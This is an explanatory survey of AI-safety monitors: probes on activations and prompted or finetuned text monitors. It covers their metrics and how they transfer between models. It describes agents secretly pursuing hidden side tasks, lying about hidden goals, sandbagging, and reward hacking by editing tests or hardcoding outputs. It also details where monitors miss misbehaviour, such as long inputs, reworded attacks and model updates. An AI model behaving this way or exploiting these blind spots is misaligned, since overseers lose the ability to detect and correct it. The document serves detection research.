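# Model-specific and model-agnostic monitors for detecting AI misbehaviour

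## What is a monitor, and what ties it to one model?

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that scores an AI model's actions, text or internal state for signs of misbehaviour. A model-specific monitor depends on one known model. Its inputs, training data, learned parameters or alarm threshold come at least partly from that model, so it may not work on another. A model-agnostic monitor, or general monitor, is meant to work unchanged on any model, including models its builders have never seen. The difference matters because AI companies often retrain, compress and replace their models, and a monitor fitted to an earlier version may lose accuracy without anyone noticing.

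### How monitoring works

Much of the research concerns agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and writes either text or a call to a tool, such as a code interpreter or an email program. Software then adds the tool's output to the conversation, and the model takes its next step. The record of a run is called a transcript.

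An agent with access to a company's code and servers can do serious damage, and its developers may be unable to rule out that it will misbehave on purpose. A model in this position is called untrusted, even if it always behaves well, because its developers can't be sure that it will. Deliberate misbehaviour is rare, so researchers usually stage it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. They then tested whether a monitor could pick out the steps that served the side task.

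A monitor is a trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. Pramod and colleagues divide it into a view (the part of the transcript it reads), a cadence (which messages it scores) and a function that turns this material into a suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold, and a score that reaches it raises an alarm, which may block an action, stop the run or send the case to a human reviewer.

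AI companies already use this kind of monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes "offline" monitoring, in which one model reviews transcripts of another model's finished work and people judge whatever it flags. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported in March that OpenAI's system used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read both the agents' tool use and their internal reasoning. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described layers that began with classifiers that read a model's internals, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. GovAI concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI had not published enough information to assess the overall effectiveness of their offline monitoring, which leaves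 research benchmarks as the main public evidence of how well it works.

### Inside the model, and what changes there

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them, and the simplest kind is a logistic regression:

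score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training chooses w so that bad examples score high and good ones low. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. The main probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) has this form. It reads the vector at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to write, so the score is available before the model acts.

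A monitor with access to a model's internals is white-box. A black-box monitor has only the model's text and actions to work with.

Developers can change a model in several ways after building a monitor for it. Finetuning is further training, which changes the network's weights. LoRA is a form of finetuning that needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, and the student may differ from the teacher in size and internal layout. After any of these changes, a text monitor still receives text, but a probe may receive vectors whose meaning has changed since it was trained. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls monitors that lose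 accuracy in this way "stale".

### Hits, false alarms and rare events

Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. Recall is the share of bad cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions and 100 of them are bad. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of the bad actions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good actions, which produces about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, finding the 90 bad actions takes about 840 hours.

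The general formula for the share of alarms that are real, known as precision, is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of actions that are bad. When π is very small, f decides almost everything. Perfect recall would raise precision in the example only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with recall still at 90%, would raise it to about 8%.

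False alarms waste reviewers' limited attention. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that do offensive security work, warns of approval fatigue when harmless calls keep going to a human. *Back to Basics* (2026) tells its monitor in the prompt that auditors will look at only the 1% of cases with the highest suspicion scores, so each false alarm can displace a real attack. Recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, which varies between studies. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%, while Hollinsworth and colleagues use 1%. In the example above, a 10% rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms.

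Many papers instead summarise a monitor with one number that needs no threshold. AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of the bad case and S⁻ is the score of the good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it averages over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false positives for any operator to use. A monitor that scores every bad action above 95% of the good actions and below the remaining 5% has an AUROC of 0.95. Yet at a 1% false-positive rate it catches no bad actions, because the threshold is higher than all their scores.

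Something close to this happened in an experiment in Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). The agent had just read a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction, and the monitor used the agent's activations to predict whether it would follow the instruction. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. The sample was small, just under the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, but the result is still a good reason not to read AUROC as a detection rate.

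False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor has n chances to raise an alarm during a harmless task, each with false-positive rate p, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, Gao calculates a probability of 40% for ten chances and 64% for twenty. A monitor that scores every step therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate per step than its operator can tolerate per task.

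Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms rare also takes data. Under Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent good cases to be 95% confident that false alarms stay within 5%, and at least 299 for a limit of 1%. Those cases have to resemble the ones the monitor will be used on, so a new model that behaves differently may require a new set.

### Five places where a monitor can depend on its model

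A monitor can depend on one model through its inputs, training examples, learned parameters or prompt, threshold, and definition of misbehaviour.

A monitor is often tied to one model mainly by the input it reads. A probe with 4,000 weights cannot accept a vector of 5,000 numbers from another network, and even if the lengths match, the same position in the vector can mean something different. Monitors that read text are easier to move between models, but some rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and they have little to read if the next model's reasoning is hidden or it writes none. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with text monitors that read only actions, because they expect that the reasoning of future models may become unreliable.

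Training examples are on-policy if the monitored model produced them and off-policy if something else did. On-policy examples contain the model's quirks, the stable habits and faults that a monitor can learn to recognise. Off-policy examples are easier to reuse. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained a falsehood, and trained probes for nine models on them. Two of those models had written 3% and 0.7% of the transcripts, and the other seven had written none.

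The resulting probes were still model-specific, because each one's learned parameters fitted the activations of a particular network. A language model monitor also has learned parameters, but it can review many different agents without changing them, and the operator steers it with a prompt. *Back to Basics* prompts the monitor to work out which actions the task required and whether the agent went beyond them, which makes sense for any agent. A developer who knew that one model tends to delete failing tests could add a sentence about it to the prompt. This would make the monitor slightly model-specific, and the developer could reverse it by deleting the sentence.

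It is easy to overlook that a monitor's alarm threshold can tie it to one model. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examined a guardrail based on text similarity, which needs no access to a model's internals. One calibration rule produced no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. On new request templates and source formats, it wrongly flagged 7.8% of Luna's replies and 35.9% of Sol's, so the calibration failed for both models, but much more often for Sol.

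A monitor's threshold can also fail when the rest of the monitor still works. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved a probe between 20 subject domains within a single model. The learned direction still ranked cases usefully, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every pair of domains. But a threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, and at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases. This result concerns changes of task rather than model, though it does show that the direction and the threshold are separate parts and that an operator may need to replace only one of them.

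The definition of misbehaviour is the least obvious of the five. Copying a password file to an outside server is a breach whichever model does it, but a wrong answer on a test may be an honest mistake by one model and deliberate underperformance by another. Hollinsworth and colleagues make this distinction for falsehoods. If a statement contradicts a fact earlier in the transcript, the transcript is enough to label it, and the label is the same for any competent model, but if the statement is about what the model itself believes or wants, the label depends on the model.

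They tested the second case with two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. Both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a monitor restricted to that text would have had no basis for telling them apart. A probe on the activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Defining this kind of misbehaviour, let alone detecting it, requires some knowledge of the model.

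Specificity is therefore a matter of degree. A monitor that uses a general language model and a general prompt, with a threshold tuned on one agent's traffic, is specific only in its threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are specific in their inputs, parameters and thresholds, but largely general in their training examples and labels. Which parts are specific also affects how much work a model change requires. To set a new threshold, the developer needs fresh scores on good behaviour. To get new probe weights, the developer has to run the labelled examples through the new model and train again, and may also need new labels if the definition behind them depends on the model.

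### White-box does not mean model-specific

Access to a model's internals and dependence on one model are separate properties of a monitor, and all four combinations exist, though many monitors are either model-specific probes or model-agnostic text monitors.

| | Built for one model | Built for many models |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | A probe trained on one network's activations | A probe designed to carry over to other networks |
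| **Black-box** | A classifier trained on one model's writing style | A language model with a general prompt |

A style classifier reads only text, but it may be useless on a model that writes differently. By contrast, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that transfer between models with some loss of accuracy.

When a trained probe beats a language model that was only prompted, the probe had two advantages, access to the activations and training on relevant examples. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* separates them by training a simple word-frequency text classifier on the same labelled calls as the probe. If the probe beats that classifier too, that is better evidence that the activations themselves helped, although a stronger text classifier might still narrow the gap.

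### What each side gives up

Duan describes the trade-off in the most common pairing, text guardrails and activation monitors. Text guardrails are easier to reuse across models but cannot read a model's internal state before it writes. Activation monitors can, but they are tied to how one particular version of a model represents information.

Gao points out that a network computes its activations from its input by a fixed rule, so someone with the whole input, knowledge of the network and unlimited computing power could work out the activations and would gain nothing by reading them directly. But real monitors have limited computing power, and a general monitor does not contain the weights of the model it judges. A probe that reads activations gets the result of applying those weights to the input without having to compute it. This fits the case of the two denials, where the text was alike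 but training had affected each model differently.

A specific monitor can thus use more information about its model, from activations, writing habits or a record of past faults, but its accuracy depends on that model staying much the same. A general monitor does without this information and does not need the model to stay the same, though its threshold may still need attention. Which is better depends on how much more the specific monitor catches while its model is unchanged, and on how much of that lead remains after an update.

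## How is a monitor built for one known model?

Most white-box monitors are probes. To build one, developers usually collect labelled transcripts, run them through the model, record its activations, fit a small classifier to those activations and choose an alarm threshold. Developers can also tailor a text monitor to one model by training it on that model's known faults or by describing those faults in the monitor's prompt.

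### From transcripts to an alarm

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). One detector was a probe that they trained separately for each model, and it is a simple example of how to build a monitor for one known model.

To get examples, they instructed the model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep lying, and then asked it which country a famous city is in. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral instructions, so that a wrong answer was a lie and not a mistake. After each answer they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, and they discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed.

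Next they ran the conversations through the model and recorded its activations at one layer, at the token where it answered yes or no. Each conversation becomes a pair (hᵢ, yᵢ), where hᵢ is the activation vector and yᵢ is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer. The logistic regression gives each vector the score pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training looks for the w and b that minimise

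L = −Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The loss L is large when a lie gets a low score or an honest answer gets a high one. Its slope with respect to w is Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢ, so each training step moves w towards the vectors of lies that scored too low and away from the vectors of honest answers that scored too high. Training does not change the monitored model's weights.

The last step is to set the threshold, which requires no examples of misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues ran the probe on the model's responses to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of the responses.

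The questions and the procedure will work on another model, but the learned numbers will not. Suppose a second network held exactly the same information in rotated form, so that h′ = Rh for some rotation R. The right weights for it would be Rw, and the old weights would compute w · Rh, which may have nothing to do with lying. Real networks differ by more than a rotation. The constant b and the threshold are positions on a scale that w defines, so they don't carry over either. The choice of layer is also specific to the model, since layer 35 may be halfway through one network and near the end of another.

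This recipe builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which combined factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a linear probe on the last few tokens of each shortened statement. A new response's score was the average of the probe's scores over its tokens. The paper reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate.

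When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt this probe, they could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole response by its average token score. With the threshold set from these averages, recall on a test of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%. A published recall figure therefore depends on how the threshold was set as well as on the probe.

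### Finding examples of bad behaviour

Examples of misbehaviour are hard to find. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) looked for reward hacking (earning a good grade without properly doing the task) in AI agents that carry out research. The agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it. The resulting benchmark has 41 runs with natural hacks and 128 with hacks that the researchers inserted. In the median run, one command out of 264 was a hack. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts from an organisation that evaluates AI models, has few natural examples of worrying behaviour, and the prompted ones are often obvious.

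Developers can fill the gap with off-policy examples. But if the monitored model wrote all the good examples and something else wrote all the bad ones, the probe can separate them perfectly by learning to recognise text that the model would not have written, and it may then miss the model's own misbehaviour. *Testing few shot coup probes*, a forum post, describes a check in which developers train the probe on off-policy bad examples, test it with on-policy ones, then replace some of the training examples with on-policy ones and test again. If a few replacements raise accuracy sharply, the original probe was probably relying on authorship.

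To guard against this shortcut, Hollinsworth and colleagues also generated off-policy examples wherever they collected lies that a model had written itself, so that authorship would not reveal the label. Their training data was almost entirely off-policy, yet their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on agents' own actions in SHADE-Arena, one of their hidden-side-task tests. Accuracy was still rising when they had used all of their roughly 153,000 training examples. Off-policy data can therefore work, at least when it is plentiful and varied.

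On-policy data doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch other kinds of lies either. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on lies that the monitored model told on instruction. They also tested it on 13 model organisms that they had finetuned to hide a behaviour and deny it. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.81 on instructed lies to 0.65 on the organisms. For a probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, it fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Cooney and colleagues retrained both probes for each organism, so the drops can't be due to using probes trained before the finetuning.

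A further test suggested that the finetuning itself made detection harder. When Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to conceal what it knew about a user's gender, instead of finetuning it to do so, their probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. Hollinsworth and colleagues later had more success with larger probes and far more data. They tested eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Their AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.63 on the worst.

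### Choosing what to compare them with

The good examples matter too, because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built a reward-hacking probe for Qwen3.5-27B from only 24 training transcripts. They used differences between average activations instead of fitting a logistic regression. To get a direction v_h, they took the average for passages in which the model moved towards a hack and subtracted the average for the rest of its reasoning. They computed a second direction, v_d, in the same way from passages in which it declined to hack.

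The two directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (0 means they are at right angles, and 1 means they are the same). Both kinds of passage tend to come late in the model's reasoning, shortly before it acts, so v_h partly marked an approaching decision. Meek and colleagues scaled both directions to length 1 and used their difference as the probe. The difference is at right angles to the sum:

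(v_h − v_d) · (v_h + v_d) = 1 − 1 = 0

The part that the two directions share therefore drops out, and what remains separates hacking from declining.

A probe without such a control may detect only the circumstances in which misbehaviour is likely. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tried three methods on three model families and report that none worked for identifying a harmful action before the model takes it. A signal may instead reflect the prompt or how the researchers constructed their two groups.

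Restricting a probe to fewer directions in the model's activations can also help it detect deception in kinds of data it wasn't trained on. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reduced the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. On three deception datasets left out of training, the probes using these components did nearly as well as probes trained on the same kind of data as the test.

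### Layers and tokens

No rule gives the best layer in advance. Cooney and colleagues searched over layers on separate validation data, and Meek and colleagues built a probe at every fourth layer before settling on layer 35. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, could produce large swings in recall once they had set a threshold. Combining layers is one way to depend less on a single choice. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

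A transcript also has many tokens, and a probe has to combine their activations into one score, a step called pooling. The simplest methods take the average over all tokens or read only the last one. An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. A max probe keeps only the highest token score. Meek and colleagues noticed that their probe's readings became volatile shortly before a hack, so they considered whether the peak might be a better warning than the average.

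These methods often give similar results on short texts but can give very different results on long ones, as Google DeepMind found when it built probes for its Gemini models.

### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model, but both kinds of monitor are built the same way. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the main training set had only 3,175 examples. The results informed probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

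The main difficulty was long inputs. The training prompts were short, while the harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. An attention probe can miss a suspicious token in a long input because its weights must add up to 1. If that token gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it has 75% of the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens but only 0.3% among 900,000, so it barely affects the average.

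Kramár and colleagues' answer was a design called MultiMax. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation into a vector yⱼ. Several "heads", each with its own learned weights vₖ, then score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score:

f = Σₖ maxⱼ (vₖ · yⱼ)

Harmless text can't dilute the maximum token score. But each extra token is another chance of an accidental high score, so false alarms can rise with length. As a compromise, the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token has less influence.

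The table gives some of their error rates. All the probes except the one marked "long training data" were trained on short prompts and short conversations.

| Probe | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
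| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention, long training data | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 44.78% |
| Highest window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |

The linear probe seems adequate on short attacks but misses almost every long one. MultiMax fixes this but raises the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts to 7.76%. Training the attention probe on long data greatly improves its performance, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The selected design performs almost as well when trained on short examples.

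Kramár and colleagues also tested changes other than long inputs. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had reworded. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. Because real attacks are very rare in their traffic, the developers chose thresholds by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. A probe can therefore have a low overall error and still miss many attacks of a particular kind.

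The results also depended on chance. A "seed" sets the random numbers that training starts from, and Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds. Choosing the seed that did best on validation data usually helped little. It lowered the test loss, their weighted error, by a median of 0.003 across designs compared with the middle-ranked seed, while changing the design could lower it from 0.064 to 0.025. But some designs varied far more between seeds. In one, the middle-ranked seed had a loss of 0.076, the seed chosen on validation data 0.045 and the best seed 0.022. A developer who rebuilds a probe by the same recipe may therefore get a noticeably better or worse monitor.

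An ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the MultiMax versions when Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public classification datasets, where the training and test examples were alike. The attention probe also beat logistic regression by about 0.03 in AUROC. These tests used Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model.

### Asking a question before reading the activations

Evidence of misbehaviour may be scattered across a long transcript. Appending a question such as "Did you lie?" can prompt the model to combine that evidence at one known token, where a probe can read it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied a probe to follow-up questions, and Cooney and colleagues later also included the question in the training data.

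Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote the answer for the model as well. After each of an agent's actions, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and ran two versions, one answered "Yes." and the other "No." Their probe detects falsehoods, so if the agent has pursued a side task, "No." should score high and "Yes." should score low. The monitor uses the difference:

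s = f(h_No) − f(h_Yes)

If something about the transcript raises both scores by the same amount, the subtraction removes it.

The wording of the question has a modest effect on average. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, asking whether the model had lied gave a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.79 for asking whether it had been honest or truthful. The effect was larger for some models, and the best wording differed between them. Changing "lie" to "honest" lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3.2, while changing "lie" to "truthful" raised it from 0.70 to 0.79 for Gemma 2 9B.

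A monitor built for one known model can also depend on what the developer expects to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared three questions, and the most specific, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", worked best for most combinations of agent and probe. In BashArena, a test with long runs, it raised AUROC by up to 0.12 over a question about unrequested actions. That gain comes from knowing what kind of misbehaviour to ask about, which a developer won't always know.

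The technique also depends on the model recognising what it has done. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did worst on a model organism trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it. They found evidence that the model did not necessarily believe, when asked, that it had this goal. When the transcript included an example of the model's own underperformance, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

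### A probe for a coding agent that cheats

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, combined many of these choices for one coding agent, the small model Qwen3-8B. The agent had up to three turns to solve each programming problem and saw test results between turns. In one version of the task, it could edit the tests as well as its solution. In the other, the tests were read-only, but it could still cheat by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. They collected 173,561 runs. GPT-5.4 judged most of them, and a simple rule labelled the rest as honest.

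Their most useful finding is that a monitor trained only on successful cheating can miss failed attempts, such as when an agent deletes one failing test and then fails another. Where the agent could edit tests, four activation monitors trained only on successful cheating had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 at detecting attempts, and three of the four did worse than guessing. The same designs scored between 0.962 and 0.998 when trained on attempts. Successful cheating was much rarer than attempted cheating in this version, but the gap remained when the researchers matched the number of positive examples. A developer who labels only the incidents that caused harm could end up with the same problem.

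Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of reading the agent's activations. An ensemble of 88 logistic regressions across 22 layers reached an AUROC of 0.974. An attention probe reached 0.982, and a version of MultiMax that averages the eight highest token scores reached 0.987. The agent wrote at most 600 tokens per turn, which may be why pooling mattered much less than it did for Gemini. A probe applied after asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" reached 0.993, but it needed another pass through the model. Combining the activation scores with simple features of the finished code raised the AUROC to 0.997, with 99% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

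These AUROCs are calculated separately for each problem, by comparing honest and cheating runs on it, and then averaged. A monitor therefore can't raise its score by recognising problems on which cheating is easy, which removes one of the shortcuts that worried Fomin and colleagues.

The cheating was less realistic. The prompt told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version explicitly allowed it to recognise the example inputs and print the answers. Without that permission, the agent cheated in about 1% of read-only runs. The probe learned mainly from cheating that the instructions allowed, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure its accuracy on deployed agents.

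### Text monitors that know a model's faults

A text monitor can use the same labelled runs. The developer can add a few examples of the model's known faults to the prompt, alongside a description of them, or train a text classifier on many examples. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses an encoder network to turn a whole run into one vector, which a linear classifier then scores. To see which actions affected the score most, the researchers deleted actions one at a time and measured the change. In hacking runs, about 54% of the total effect came from the first fifth of the run. A developer can use this check to see whether a classifier is responding to the hack or to habits that come before it.

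The cleanest way to measure how much examples of a model's known faults help a monitor would be to run one text monitor twice on the same transcripts, with and without those examples. Jiang and colleagues came close to this, but they compared different kinds of monitor. They trained several text and code detectors on the agent's own runs and prompted Qwen3-8B to act as a monitor with no examples.

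| Monitor | AUROC, editable tests | AUROC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-8B, no examples | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Word-frequency classifier, trained | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| CodeBERT, a small code model, trained | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| 15 features of code structure, trained | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| The same 15 features and 7 more, trained | 0.991 | 0.973 |

Training on the agent's runs improved detection greatly when the agent could tamper with tests, but when the agent could not, none of the trained detectors beat the prompted monitor. Known examples seem to help most with faults that a general monitor handles badly. However, the prompted monitor was a small model, and the trained detectors might have had a smaller advantage over a stronger one.

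The 15-feature classifier shows the danger of fitting a monitor too closely to one fault. It was excellent at detecting cheating when the agent could edit tests, but no better than guessing when the agent could not. Adding the seven extra features, which detect example inputs and outputs copied into the code, fixed this, but someone had to know about that form of cheating first.

Good results from text alone are less surprising here because the cheating is visible in the finished files. The forum post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* argues that probes add little in such cases.

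Researchers can test how a monitor would handle an undiscovered fault by withholding what they know from it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) does this while a model is in training. Its text monitor gets a description of the task and of reward hacking in general, but not of the loophole the researchers left open. They train the main probe, which uses an attention version of MultiMax, on other kinds of task, and a second probe on the loophole itself.

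## How well do general monitors judge models they were not built for?

Developers build general monitors in two main ways. They can prompt an existing language model with a description of misbehaviour and ask it to score a transcript, or they can finetune a language model on labelled examples of many kinds of misbehaviour. Both kinds of monitor take text as input, so they can score a transcript from any model, but they may not judge every model equally well.

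### From a prompt to a score

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper et al., 2026) studies prompted monitors for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The monitors read the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, but not the agent's reasoning. Each monitor writes an analysis, then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

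A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on the scale it uses to answer. Storf and colleagues measure accuracy with partial AUROC, which considers only thresholds with a false-positive rate of up to 20%. Perfect performance scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.27 when it answered yes or no, 0.50 when the researchers averaged five such answers, and 0.905 when it gave a single rating out of ten. With a single yes-or-no answer, the operator has no threshold to adjust.

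A finetuned monitor can produce a finely graded score without writing any analysis. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, prompt a model to answer 1 for misbehaviour or 0 for none, and measure the probability it assigns to each digit:

score = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

Training raises the probability of the correct digit and ignores all the other tokens.

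In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) finetuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to read another model's reasoning and a description of the behaviour to look for. A linear classifier on OwlSight's last activation vector gives the probability that the description applies. OwlSight is still a black-box monitor because it uses its own activations, not those of the model it judges. Its training data covers 11 categories, including deception, sabotage and privacy leaks.

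### Harmful actions and bad intentions

A general monitor can flag actions that are harmful whichever model takes them, such as sending a password file to an outside server. Or it can try to classify intentional misalignment, where a model does something it knows its developers don't want. Evidence of intent would be more useful to developers, because a model that meant to cause harm is more likely to try again than one that made a mistake. But an intent classifier is much harder to evaluate.

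Researchers can test a monitor for harmful actions by searching for harmful runs that it misses. If the harmful action is copying a file off a server, for example, a program can check whether the file left, so each miss is a clear failure. But a program can't check an agent's intention this way. If an agent deletes a log file and writes in its reasoning that this will hide an earlier action, its intention is plain. Without that reasoning, the deletion could be routine tidying. A search for cases that a classifier of intent gets wrong will therefore tend to find cases that people can't label either.

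Storf and colleagues built their test data by giving agents a hidden side task. They labelled a run as scheming only if an automatic check confirmed that the agent had completed the task. They dropped the runs that failed the check, about 49% of those with a side task, because they couldn't tell a failed attempt from an ignored instruction. The remaining labels are reliable, but the test can't measure how well a monitor catches failed attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that monitors trained only on successful cheating can be very bad at catching them.

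Model organisms don't fully solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to give a false answer may have come to believe it, or may simply have learned to repeat it. Showing that the model believes otherwise is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can already detect, for example in the model's reasoning.

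### Training on one kind of misbehaviour, testing on another

No developer can collect examples of every kind of misbehaviour, so a finetuned monitor is general only if its training carries over to new kinds. Martin and Roger tested this by finetuning Qwen3 models of 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters with LoRA. One training set had 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. Another covered chemical weapons in the same way. The third, an unrelated comparison, had 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

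The main test used agent transcripts from ControlArena, a collection of environments in which agents run real code. The monitor had to decide whether an agent had done something dangerous that nobody had asked for. Martin and Roger trained some models directly on this task, using two of the environments, and kept two others for testing. A model trained only on cyber harm recovered 75% of the gain from direct training:

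(A_cyber − A_untrained) / (A_direct − A_untrained) = 0.75

Here A is the AUROC on the held-out test environments. The result is encouraging because the cyber-harm data is about misbehaviour in users' requests, while the test is about misbehaviour in an agent's actions. Of the unrelated datasets, the cyber-harm data was the closest to the test and helped the most.

Cyber-harm data still helped when the researchers also had some ControlArena examples. Accuracy was still rising when cyber-harm examples outnumbered ControlArena ones by 14 to 1. The gain didn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt, or on whether the monitor answered with digits or with "yes" and "no". It also extended to monitors that reason before they answer. Training Qwen3-8B to give single-token answers about cyber harm, without reasoning, raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when it was tested with reasoning.

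Martin and Roger also trained a monitor without labels. The model first labelled the transcripts itself, with reasoning switched on, and then learned to give the same answers in a single token. After five rounds, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true labels. This could help detect a new kind of misbehaviour that has no labelled examples, provided the model can already recognise some cases.

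But training on a single task also caused two failures, because the model learned its task from the data and relied too little on the prompt. In the first, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing", a model trained on cyber harm with a prompt that covered only cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation. In the second, "sticking", they showed the trained model similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. It kept answering yes to the harmful ones, though it had answered this question correctly before training. Sticking is more serious for a general monitor, because an operator who rewrites the prompt may still get the old classifier.

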